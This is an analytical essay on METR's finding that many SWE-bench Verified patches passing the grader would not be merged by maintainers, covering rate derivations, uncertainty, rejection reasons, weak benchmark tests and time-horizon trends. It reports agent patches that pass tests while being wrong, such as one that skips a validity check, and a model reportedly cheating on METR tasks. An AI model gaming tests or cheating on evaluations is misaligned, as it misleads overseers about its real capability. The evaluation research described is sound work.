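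### The rates behind the two gaps

METR divides only the merge rate by the 68% golden baseline. The grader's score stays as it is, because every golden patch passes the grader. Let *G* be the average grader pass rate and *M* the average merge rate, both as percentages of all tasks. Then

G − M = 34.9

G − (M ÷ 0.68) = 24.2

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (M ÷ 0.68) − M = 10.7, so *M* is about 22.7% and *G* is about 57.6%. The adjusted merge rate is 22.7 ÷ 0.68, or about 33.4%.

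These results are calculated from rounded figures, so they could be off by a point or two. They agree reasonably well with the patch counts, which give a grader pass rate of 56%.

On these figures, the maintainers accepted roughly 100 of the 265 AI patches that had passed the grader, or about 40%. If they had accepted AI patches as often as human ones, they would have accepted about 180. The agents' passing patches were therefore accepted nearly 60% as often as the human fixes.

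| Average over the five models (derived) | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which maintainers would merge the agent's patch | 23% | 33% |
| Passing patches that maintainers would merge | 40% | 58% |
| Passing patches that maintainers would refuse | 60% | 42% |

The adjusted gap is the better test of whether AI patches fall short. Because METR counted failing patches as refused, the unadjusted merge rate could not exceed the grader pass rate, and refusing even one passing patch would create a gap. The adjusted gap, by contrast, would have been zero if maintainers had accepted 68% of the passing AI patches, and negative if they had accepted more.

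Multiplying a benchmark score by the acceptance rates makes more sense than subtracting either gap, because the gaps are not fixed amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the grader on only about 32% of the tasks, so its score had less room to fall than that of a model that passed 66%. For a model with a grader score of 60%, the acceptance rates imply that maintainers would merge its patch on about 24% of tasks, or 35% after adjustment, provided its patches resembled those in the study.

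### Different meanings of “half”

METR says in its summary that maintainers would not merge roughly half of passing patches, "even after adjusting for noise". The derived averages are 60% before adjustment and 42% after it. "Half" is acceptable shorthand for a figure between the two, but "about two in five" describes the adjusted result better.

The share of passing patches that maintainers refused also varied by model. METR reports that unadjusted merge rates were roughly one-third to one-half of grader pass rates, so maintainers refused between half and two-thirds of the passing patches. Dividing the merge rates by the baseline lowers the refused share to between about a quarter and a half. Only the models with the lowest merge rates relative to their pass rates had half of their passing patches refused after this adjustment.

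Beth Barnes, METR's founder, used "half" in two senses in a podcast interview, which thetranscriptdesk published in edited form as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Barnes first said that roughly half of the passing patches would not be mergeable, and then that maintainers merged them at about half the rate of the golden patches, which are the human fixes. Both can be true only if maintainers accept every golden patch. Barnes also said that reviewers had refused 40% of the human fixes, but the published figure is 32%. If maintainers had accepted 50% of the agents' patches and 60% of the human ones, the agents would have reached 83% of the human rate. The published figures put them at about 58%, a much larger gap.

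Press reports have mixed the figures too. LeadDev writes that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, which is correct for the unadjusted decisions. It then gives the average merge rate as 24.2 points below the benchmark score, without mentioning that this gap is adjusted. With a grader pass rate of 58%, a 24.2-point gap would mean that maintainers rejected only 42% of passing patches. The unadjusted gap, which is consistent with LeadDev's range, is 34.9 points. The article also compares METR's results with one developer's experience of moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, but the study included neither model.

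The Decoder explains the 68% baseline and notes that METR normalized all its results. The 24-point gap it reports is therefore correct, although the article doesn't label it as adjusted. The headline refers to "AI-written code" in general, which is broader than the evidence. The article also says that about half of the passing patches would "never" get merged, but the maintainers judged only the agents' first submissions.

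*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding as a fault of both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, but the maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches only for Verified.

### Why maintainers refused a third of the human fixes

The maintainers refused 15 of 47 golden patches, the fixes that their own projects had merged, but their progress ratings suggest that these decisions were not close to arbitrary. On average, they rated the golden patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated around 85% of them at 80% or more.

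About 40 of the 47 golden patches reached the 80% mark, but 32 were accepted. So at least eight of the 15 rejected patches were near misses in the maintainers' own judgment. METR takes this as a sign that the last stretch before a merge is partly subjective. That seems right, and the review procedure probably made this subjectivity more visible, since even a request to change one line counted as a rejection.

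Dividing by 68% corrects for maintainers who refuse good patches, but it assumes that they never accept bad ones. Reviewers who disagree this much about good code probably let some poor code through as well. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they accept one bad patch in ten. If *p* is the share of the agents' passing patches that are good enough to merge, then

0.40 = 0.68*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

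which gives a *p* of about 52%. The simple adjustment gives nearly 60%. Nobody measured how often the maintainers accepted bad patches, but any such errors would make the agents' adjusted merge rate too high, and they could bring the true share of unmergeable patches close to METR's "roughly half".

The mix of issues may also favour the agents. METR picked the golden patches at random from all 95 issues, including ones that most models failed. The passing AI patches come disproportionately from issues the models could solve, which are presumably easier. If maintainers accept human fixes for easy issues more often, a fair baseline for the AI patches would be higher than 68%, and the agents' shortfall would be larger.

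### How uncertain the gap is

METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the 68% baseline were exact. The baseline comes from 32 acceptances out of 47, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 54% to 80%. The table applies these values to the derived averages, with all figures calculated before rounding.

| Golden baseline | Adjusted merge rate | Gap below grader pass rate | Passing patches refused, after adjustment |
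|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 42% | 16 points | 27% |
| 68% | 33% | 24 points | 42% |
| 80% | 28% | 29 points | 51% |

METR's standard error of 2.7 implies a range of about 19 to 29 points, but it covers only the uncertainty from the AI patches. Including the uncertainty from the 47 human fixes, and treating the two sources as independent, widens the range to very roughly 16 to 33 points. The human fixes contribute more of this uncertainty than all the AI patches do. Reviewing the other 48 human fixes would have made the result more precise with fairly little extra work.

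The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The adjusted gap would disappear only if the baseline were about 40%, which would mean that the maintainers had rejected around 28 of the golden patches instead of 15.

METR also tested its assumption that the grader never fails a patch a maintainer would merge. The extra reviews of 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and on one issue (3.7%) the grader had rejected a valid patch. METR applied this rate to all failing patches and got similar results. On the derived averages, the correction adds about 1.6 points to the unadjusted merge rate and reduces the adjusted gap to about 22 points.

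However, one case in 27 is weak evidence of how often the grader wrongly fails patches. A 95% interval for that rate reaches about 19%, and a rate that high would shrink the adjusted gap to about 12 points. Even this interval may be too narrow, because METR did not choose the failing patches at random. There would still be a gap, but its size depends on the quality of the benchmark's tests as well as on the maintainers.

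### Counting patches that were nearly ready

If the maintainers rejected patches mostly over small matters of taste, a looser standard should remove most of the gap. METR tested this by counting a patch as successful if it passed the grader and the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Before adjustment, the gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points (standard error 2.0).

METR describes the adjusted results as very similar to the main ones, with scores again roughly half the grader's. Its published figures suggest a somewhat smaller shortfall. A gap of 23.8 points means the agents met the looser standard on about 34% of tasks. Since about 85% of the golden patches met it, the adjusted figure is 34 ÷ 0.85, or about 40%. This is about 18 points below the grader pass rate, compared with 24 under the stricter standard.

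Assuming that the maintainers rated every patch they accepted above the looser standard's 80% mark, about a third of the passing AI patches they refused also exceeded it (11.1 of the 34.9 points), compared with more than half of the refused human-written "golden" patches. So the maintainers thought most of the passing AI patches they refused needed substantial work. This makes it harder to dismiss the gap as fussiness, though a progress rating is as much a matter of opinion as a merge decision.

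### Three projects with different gaps

The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn (standard error 4.6), 23.3 in Sphinx (4.1) and 43.1 in pytest (5.2). Chance could easily account for the difference between scikit-learn and Sphinx, but it is very unlikely to explain why pytest's gap is about 20 points larger than Sphinx's.

Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the agents' worse results there don't necessarily mean they write worse code for pytest. The adjustment removes a reviewer's general strictness only if the baseline comes from that reviewer's own decisions on human code. If METR used the pooled 68% for each project, an unusually strict pytest reviewer would make the agents look worse there. If it used a separate baseline for each project, the pytest baseline rests on very few human fixes. The standard error doesn't account for either problem.

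This variation matters because METR had no reviewer for most of the benchmark. According to Brand and Denain, five projects supply over 80% of the tasks. METR's sample includes two of them, scikit-learn and Sphinx, but not Django, the mathematics library SymPy or the plotting library Matplotlib.

Django alone could shift the overall result a good deal. Suppose it makes up half of the benchmark, and the remaining tasks have METR's average gap of 24.2 points. The gap for the whole benchmark would then be about 21 points if Django's gap matched scikit-learn's, and about 34 if it matched pytest's.

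The three projects are better evidence about small repairs to mature, popular Python libraries with demanding reviewers. The gap appeared in every project, under four different reviewers, so one eccentric maintainer is unlikely to have produced the whole result. But the tasks leave little room for disagreement over design. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that found 78% of the benchmark's changes touched only functions and not classes, the larger units that group functions and data. The average change involved 1.87 functions. A new feature that spans many files would give a maintainer far more to object to.

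The sample also can't show how agents would perform on private code. Brand and Denain point out that models have probably seen these public projects in training, including their structure and style conventions. An agent in a company's unfamiliar code would lack that advantage and might break more of the local conventions. But the company's reviewers might care less about those conventions than scikit-learn's maintainers do, so the gap there could be larger or smaller than the one METR measured.

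## Why maintainers turned down patches that had passed

Some of the passing patches that maintainers rejected did not work. Others worked, but the maintainers did not want the code in their project. Almost everyone would count the first kind as a failure, but people disagree about whether the second kind is one.

### The reasons METR recorded

METR sorted the refusals by the main reason maintainers gave on their forms. It ranked these reasons from least to most serious: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of core functionality. It put refusals without a documented reason in an "other" category.

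A patch that is both broken and badly written presumably counts as broken, so poor quality is probably more common than the quality category suggests. The 2026 form also put all quality problems under one heading, so the results don't distinguish an unwanted comment from a design that will be hard to maintain. In its August 2025 review, METR had scored documentation, formatting and other problems, such as brittle code, separately.

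METR published four of the reviews as examples. Maintainers refused two of the patches for code quality, one for problems with core functionality and one for breaking other code. In the Hacker News thread *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (mustaphah, 2026), one commenter noticed that a maintainer had refused a patch over a comment in the code, and thought such pedantry weakened the whole study, but four examples are too few to show how common refusals like that were.

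According to The Decoder, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Another commenter in the thread, kqr, estimated by eye from METR's chart that maintainers rejected roughly a quarter of all passing patches for this reason. Maintainers rejected about 60% of passing patches before adjustment, so by that estimate about two in five rejections were for functional errors. The maintainers judged the patches without test results, and some of these objections may have been mistaken.

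### How the reasons differed between models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both the grader and the maintainers, but it also drew more objections about core functionality. This was partly because it had more passing patches for maintainers to object to (51, compared with 30), so its passing patches were not necessarily broken more often.

Claude Opus 4 passed the grader on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate barely rose. METR describes the change as a shift from patches that failed the grader to patches that failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed just three more tasks than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality. The maintainers saw real progress at both steps, although the benchmark score rose clearly only at the first.

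GPT-5 passed the grader about as often as the two newest Claude models, but METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Small differences between models don't mean much with so few patches per model, divided among four reasons for rejection, but METR treats GPT-5's weakness as a large one.

### How a wrong patch passes

A task in SymPy, the mathematics library, shows how a faulty patch can pass the benchmark. It is the main example in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025). SymPy lets users create a point from two coordinates and raises an error if either is imaginary. Users can also switch off a setting, `evaluate`, to stop SymPy from simplifying expressions. The issue reported that with this setting off, even the ordinary point (1, 2) caused the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted."

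The faulty check was:

`if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):`

`im(a)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. For a real number it should be zero, which Python treats as false. With `evaluate` off, SymPy leaves `im(a)` as an unsimplified expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects every number.

The human fix replaced `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, which raises the error only when SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. An agent called CodeStory instead put the whole check under `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips it when `evaluate` is false. SymPy then accepts (1, 2), as the issue required, but it also accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate.

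The patch passed because none of the benchmark's tests used an imaginary coordinate with `evaluate` off. In Wang and colleagues' extra test, which covers this case, the human fix raises the error, while the agent's patch creates the invalid point.

Gaps like this are common. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, made small, deliberately wrong changes to the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified and ran the benchmark's tests on the results. On 77% of the tasks, at least one wrong version passed. They then examined a sample of 77 of these tasks to see what the tests had missed:

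- In 56%, the tests tried too few inputs, as in the SymPy case.
- In 19%, they skipped some of the paths through the code that the fix had changed.
- In 17%, they checked the result too loosely. One Django test checks the contents of a list of pages but not whether each item is the right type of object.
- In 8%, they ran in a clean setup and missed faults that depend on existing settings.

The affected code can also lie outside the function that the tests check. Another Django task called for a change to how `escape()` writes special characters. A second function, `urlize()`, reads that output when it turns web addresses into links. The human fix updated both functions, but an agent called Trae updated only `escape()`. Its patch passed because the tests checked only that function, even though `urlize()` was still written for the old format.

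Sometimes a suitable test already exists, but the grader does not run it because the original pull request did not change the file containing it. Wang and colleagues found a Django patch that encoded session data in a form Django's own decoding function could not read. A test elsewhere in the project caught the fault.

The grader can also misread the test results. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the program that extracts results from the test log often failed when an entry ran over two lines, and could record a line of description as a test name. After correcting it, they found 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing.

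### Independent counts of wrong patches

Several groups have tried to measure how many passing patches are wrong. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues did the first check in 2024, examining 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent by hand, and found that 12.75% were incorrect but had passed. Those patches came from the original SWE-bench, before OpenAI screened the tasks.

Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, except those that only check coding conventions, and 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the human fix passed. They then gave a language model each patch along with the human fix, and asked it to write tests that one would pass and the other would fail. In these tests, 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the human fix.

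A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong, so the researchers reviewed 77 such patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify what the code should do in the disputed cases. From these results, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The share would be about 31% if every undecided patch were wrong too.

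Most of the 22 incorrect patches did what the issue asked, but 11 of these broke something that had worked before and three made needless changes to the program's behaviour. Of the rest, six fixed only part of the problem and two contained plain coding errors. In METR's terms, roughly 14 would belong under "breaks other code" and eight under "core functionality".

UTBoost used a language model to write new tests and flagged any patch that behaved differently from the human fix. Two of the researchers reviewed the flagged cases and found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. This figure covers only the tasks with known problems, so it isn't the error rate across all tasks.

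Boxi Yu, who led that work, also led a more aggressive attempt, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). A language model first wrote tests for lines of code connected to the human fix but never run by the existing tests. It then wrote incorrect patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches by 30 leading agents (19.8%) and lowered the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests rejected only about 1% of the same patches.

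A model that sees the human fix while writing tests may produce tests that require details a different, valid fix would lack. The SWE-ABS team inspected its tests for all 500 tasks, found this fault in 53 tasks, and corrected those tests before the final count. Leaving out the 53 tasks would lower the rejected share to about 15%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 in 500 is the share of tasks with faulty added tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the share of valid patches rejected by the final SWE-ABS tests.

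One of the SWE-ABS team's own examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a patch is wrong. The task, from a Django issue, was to pass a password to the PostgreSQL database program in a new way. The human fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches do not. All 25 passed the original test because its password, "secret", is already text. They fail the new test, which uses a number. Whether they are wrong depends on whether Django should accept a numeric password.

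Li and colleagues were stricter about which tests they kept. Each new test had to pass on the human fix and fail on at least one wrong version. It also had to pass on rewritten versions of the human fix that behaved identically, for example with different variable names. This last requirement and a screening step removed 23% of the candidate tests. Of the previously passing patches by ten leading agents, 329 (about 8.5%) failed the remaining tests. The researchers checked 66 of these by hand and reported at most one doubtful rejection.

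Some of their tests still look debatable. For a scikit-learn task, they added inputs for which rounding a number and cutting off its decimals give different results. Unless the issue asked for one or the other, a maintainer could reasonably accept either.

| Study | Passing patches examined | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, 2024 | 251, from the original SWE-bench | 12.75% |
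| Wang and colleagues | 877 | 7.8% by running all the project's tests, about 11% estimated in total |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850 | About 8.5% |

An agent's score depends heavily on which tests are used. Trae with the Doubao Seed Code model lost 16.6 points under the SWE-ABS tests and 6.4 points under those of Li and colleagues. The SWE-ABS tests probably reject some valid patches, and Li and colleagues' tests probably miss some wrong ones. When Li and colleagues ran the UTBoost method on the same ten agents, it rejected 129 patches, of which their own tests had caught only 14. Each method misses faults that the other finds, so the true share of wrong patches among these agents could be higher than Li and colleagues' figure.

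### How the counts compare with METR's refusals

The broader studies of SWE-bench Verified put the share of wrong patches at roughly 8% to 20%. kqr read a little higher share, a quarter, from METR's chart. A maintainer may notice faults that generated tests miss, but may also misjudge code that they cannot run through the usual checks. The studies also used different agents, so I would not read much into the gap.

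Faulty behaviour explains only part of METR's result. If code quality did not matter, between 8% and 20% of passing patches would still fail, or about 25% on kqr's reading, compared with the 42% that maintainers rejected after adjustment. A benchmark score of 60% would then correspond to about 45% to 55% of tasks solved, instead of 35%.

The results for individual projects also suggest that broken code doesn't fully explain METR's gap. The SWE-ABS tests caught at least one wrong patch on 80% of the Sphinx tasks, 47% of the pytest tasks and 28% of the scikit-learn tasks. If broken patches were the main reason for the gap, Sphinx should have had the largest one, but pytest's was nearly twice as large as Sphinx's. The comparison is rough, because a task counts even if only one of 30 agents got it wrong. But it is consistent with pytest's single reviewer being unusually strict or caring more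 about quality.

The stronger tests also help to explain GPT-5's results. When every model used the same simple harness, about 25% of the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones, as did 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5's code therefore seems to have worked about as often as the others'. This supports METR's view that GPT-5's particular weakness was code quality, which neither set of tests measures.

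### Whether code quality should count

Some programmers think that refusals over quality reveal more about maintainers than about agents. In the thread that mustaphah opened, a commenter called chii compared agents to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Early programmers, who wrote those instructions by hand, scoffed at compilers' output, but compilers became standard anyway. By this analogy, code that looks strange to a person may be perfectly good if agents are going to maintain it.

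Reviewers disagree about good style even when people wrote the code, as maintainers' rejection of some golden patches suggests. One commenter recalled many arguments over whether code should be longer and cover more cases, or shorter.

But the comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks. A compiler follows fixed rules meant to preserve what the source code does, and people keep editing the source code rather than the compiled output. An agent's patch becomes part of the source code, so whoever makes the next change has to build on it. The comparison would fit better if projects kept only their written instructions and had an agent regenerate the program each time.

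Messy code may also be a burden for agents. The commenter coderenegade pointed out that users pay for every piece of text a model processes, so code with clear, repeated patterns should be cheaper for an agent to extend. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result. If it is wrong, projects might end up with code that only very good agents can maintain, as another commenter predicted. People would then struggle to check the agents' work.

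The quality category also includes practical problems, not just matters of taste. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that a patch can have while passing every test, including duplicated logic, fragile assumptions, poor error handling and heavier use of computing resources. Several of these can cause bugs later. Maintainers also have reason to object to unrequested changes, since Wang and colleagues traced eight of their 22 incorrect patches to faulty changes that the human fix did not contain. Some extra changes are useful, though, because they handle cases that the human contributor overlooked.

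Tests can check some of what reviewers ask for. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) has two working repairs, one that breaks a stated engineering requirement and one that meets it, and a separate test that tells them apart. An objection that a patch breaks such a requirement does not depend on taste, although a test can only check a requirement that somebody has written down. Other new benchmarks have people or models score quality against a list of criteria.

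It is less clear how hard the quality problems are to fix. One commenter's agent wrote a working tool in about 480 lines and, when asked for a simpler version, produced more than 600. The commenter got it below 230 by hand. Others said that a second request to simplify usually worked, and one reported cutting the code by about 60% this way. These are anecdotes, but the successful attempts support METR's view that better instructions could remove many of the quality objections.

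For now, the extra work falls on maintainers. scikit-learn, one of METR's three projects, tells contributors not to submit AI-generated pull requests unless they have checked every change by hand and can explain their decisions. It says shallow submissions "create unnecessary work for maintainers."

Code quality should count in a forecast of what these projects will merge, because the maintainers who reject the code would have to look after it. It should count for much less in a measure of whether an agent can fix a bug, and studies of incorrect patches are a better guide to that. If agents take over maintenance, objections to naming or comments will probably fade, but brittle or duplicated code will still cause trouble. METR grouped all quality objections into one category, so we can't tell how many refusals were of each kind.

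## The dispute over whether merge rates were rising

If grader pass rates and merge rates rose together, forecasters could discount the benchmark score. The gap would matter much more if pass rates kept rising while merge rates stayed flat. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than pass rates, and a blogger then argued from the same data that merge rates had not risen since early 2025.

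### METR's trend estimate

METR fitted one straight line to the five models' grader pass rates by release date and another to their adjusted merge rates. The merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rates (standard error 5.5), with a 95% range from about 1 point faster to 20 points slower. METR called this result only suggestive because it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

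The difference between the two lines can hide the fact that both go up. Let *g* be the yearly rise in the grader pass rate and *m* the yearly rise in the unadjusted merge rate. METR reports a difference of 15.5 points without the adjustment, so

g − m = 15.5

g − (m ÷ 0.68) = 9.6

This gives an *m* of about 12.5 points and a *g* of about 28. The adjusted merge rate therefore rose by about 18 points a year, roughly two-thirds of the grader's pace.

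The share of passing patches fit to merge probably held steady or improved a little, even though merge rates rose more slowly than pass rates. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing patches from every model, 58% after adjustment, a 28-point rise in the pass rate would have produced a 16-point rise in the merge rate, and the gap would have widened by 12 points a year. METR's figure was slightly lower, at 9.6 points a year. If so, a forecaster could keep multiplying benchmark scores by about the same fraction to estimate merge rates.

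But the estimate changes a great deal with the choice of data:

| Data | How much faster the grader pass rate rose (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Patches rated over 80% of the way to a merge, unadjusted | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Only models that were the best at release, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
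| Sphinx, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The unadjusted difference is clearly significant, but it isn't better evidence than the adjusted one, because it includes an effect of reviewer strictness that the adjustment removes. Strict reviewers who reject a third of good patches also reduce the slope of the merge-rate line by a third.

Restricting the sample to models that were the best at release removes only GPT-5, but it shrinks the difference by more than half. GPT-5 came late in the series, and its weaker code quality lowered the end of the merge-rate line. The standard error also more than doubles, which METR does not explain. By a rough calculation, losing one model out of five should raise it only slightly. Either way, the 4.1-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

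In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than grader pass rates, though chance could explain that. The difference between scikit-learn and Sphinx on this measure is about 33 points a year, with a standard error of about 13, which is harder to explain by chance. That difference may come from the reviewers as much as the projects.

As with the average gap, METR's standard errors account only for the sampling of patches, not for how the lines might have differed with five other models.

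### The argument that merge rates had stalled

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a March 2026 post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, analyzes only the merge rates, not the grader's scores. The blogger saw a possible step up in late 2024 and flat rates from early 2025.

To check this impression, the blogger compared three descriptions of the data: a steady slope, a step followed by a flat line, and one constant rate throughout. A more flexible description can always fit the points it has already seen at least as well as a simpler one. Leave-one-out testing avoids rewarding that flexibility. The analyst removes one model, fits the description to the other four, predicts the missing merge rate and records the error. After repeating this for all five models, the analyst averages the squared errors:

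score = (e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + e₄² + e₅²) ÷ 5

The blogger calls this a Brier score, and lower is better. The square root of each score gives a typical error in percentage points.

| Description | Score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

Both descriptions in which merge rates stay flat after early 2025 did better than the one in which they rise steadily. Entropic Thoughts concludes that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year."

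In *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the Entropic Thoughts newsletter announcing the post, the blogger admits to being a pessimist who describes a slight positive trend as no trend.

### What five points can show

The four models on the flat part of the chart came out between February and September 2025, so the data cover seven months, not a year. In a postscript, the blogger acknowledges reports of another step up in newer models, but replies that people had made similar claims throughout 2025. The blogger was right that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unknown whether merge rates improved with those models.

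The test is also weak. The three typical errors differ by less than one and a half points. The constant scored best, which implies that nothing improved even between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR described a large increase in pass rates between those two models, and the blogger also saw a possible step there, so the test probably has too little data to detect changes of this size.

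Leave-one-out testing especially penalizes a slope here because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model. To predict Claude 3.5 Sonnet's merge rate, the analyst has to extend a line backwards from four models released close together, so small variations in those four models' rates produce a large error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also the only model before the step, so once the analyst removes it, the remaining data contain no information about the earlier level.

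By a rough calculation, merge rates could have been rising by 18 points a year, the pace of METR's full trend, even if the line fitted to the four 2025 models were flat. The data are equally compatible with a fall. Each model's adjusted merge rate comes from about 95 tasks and has a standard error of about six points, which gives the line's slope a standard error of about 14 points a year if the patches are treated as independent.

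Several readers of the post also objected that the sample mixes different kinds of model. Three are from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line, one is from its larger Opus line, and GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model. These readers thought the fairest comparison was among the Sonnets, which appear to improve with each release. This is reasonable, but it leaves only three data points, and choosing them after seeing the results makes it easier to find a trend.

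Another reader argued that merge decisions can hide progress because a single fault can get a patch rejected. An agent's patches might go from five faults to one without changing its merge rate, which would then rise suddenly once the last fault was gone. METR's breakdown of rejections fits this argument. Claude Opus 4 had a merge rate close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

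Some readers thought the models had changed less than the software around them. METR's data can't show whether they were right, because every model ran in the same harness. If better harnesses produced much of the practical improvement in 2025, the study's merge rates would not reflect it.

Similar tests on longer series have produced a different result. Epoch AI applied cross-validation, which includes leave-one-out testing, to four measures of AI capability from 2023 onwards. Three showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Two lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But these measures largely reflect automatically scored tests, so they show that capabilities were rising, not that more of the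 code was fit to merge.

The post therefore gives good reason not to read a steady improvement into METR's merge rates, but the evidence falls well short of supporting its claim that there was no improvement.

### From merge rates to time horizons

METR also translated the results into time horizons, its best-known measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a person needs:

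P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, where log *t* = *a* ÷ *b*.

For SWE-bench Verified, METR used time estimates from OpenAI's annotators. These are ranges, so METR took the geometric mean of each range's endpoints. A task rated at 15 minutes to an hour becomes √(15 × 60), or 30 minutes. METR then fitted one curve to the grader's results and another to the maintainers' decisions.

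| Model | Horizon by the grader | Horizon by the maintainers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 42 minutes |

METR says the grader's overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is roughly sevenfold. The ratio ranges from about 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 20 for GPT-5, so seven is not a general conversion factor.

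One of METR's charts gives the average difference as 27.5 hours, which can't be right because the longest horizon in the analysis is 50 minutes. The five differences average 27.4 minutes, so the label almost certainly should read "minutes". The mistake does not affect the horizons. The chart's confidence interval, 20.4 to 262.1, is presumably in minutes too, which would still put its upper end above four hours.

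The interval is so wide because the tasks differ too little in length. About nine in ten of the benchmark's tasks fall into the two shortest ranges, so these largely determine each curve. METR often has to extend the curve beyond those ranges to find where it crosses 50%.

Suppose the short tasks take four minutes and the next group takes 30. If a model succeeds on 45% of the short tasks and 30% of the longer ones, its horizon is about two minutes. If it succeeds on 55% of the short tasks instead, its horizon is about six minutes. METR's sample probably contains fewer than 40 short tasks, so a ten-point difference could easily happen by chance.

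Estimates of the trend are even less certain. METR found that the grader's horizons had a doubling time 9.8 months shorter than the other set's, but the confidence interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer, which METR called "so wide that it is hard to take seriously." METR stands by only one conclusion from this analysis, that the grader overstates the horizons by a large amount.

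### What this means for METR's main series

METR's main time-horizon series uses a different set of tasks, so dividing its results by seven would not correct them. Even with automated scoring, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in the main series, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, compared with 39 minutes on SWE-bench Verified.

The difference in ability behind a sevenfold difference in time horizon also depends on the lengths involved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If SWE-bench tasks behave similarly, most of the fall from 50 minutes to 8 lies in a range where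 a small loss of ability shortens the horizon a lot.

The effect on forecasts depends on the trend, which METR could not measure. If a stricter standard cut every horizon to a seventh, the doubling time would stay the same and each milestone would arrive 2.8 doublings later, or about ten months later at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If horizons also doubled more slowly under the stricter standard, the delay would keep growing.

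Checks on the main series have found its trend more reliable than its levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not vary the standard for success, so the analysis does not show whether the trend would hold if success meant producing code that maintainers would merge.

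The standard for success can matter just as much in the main series. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

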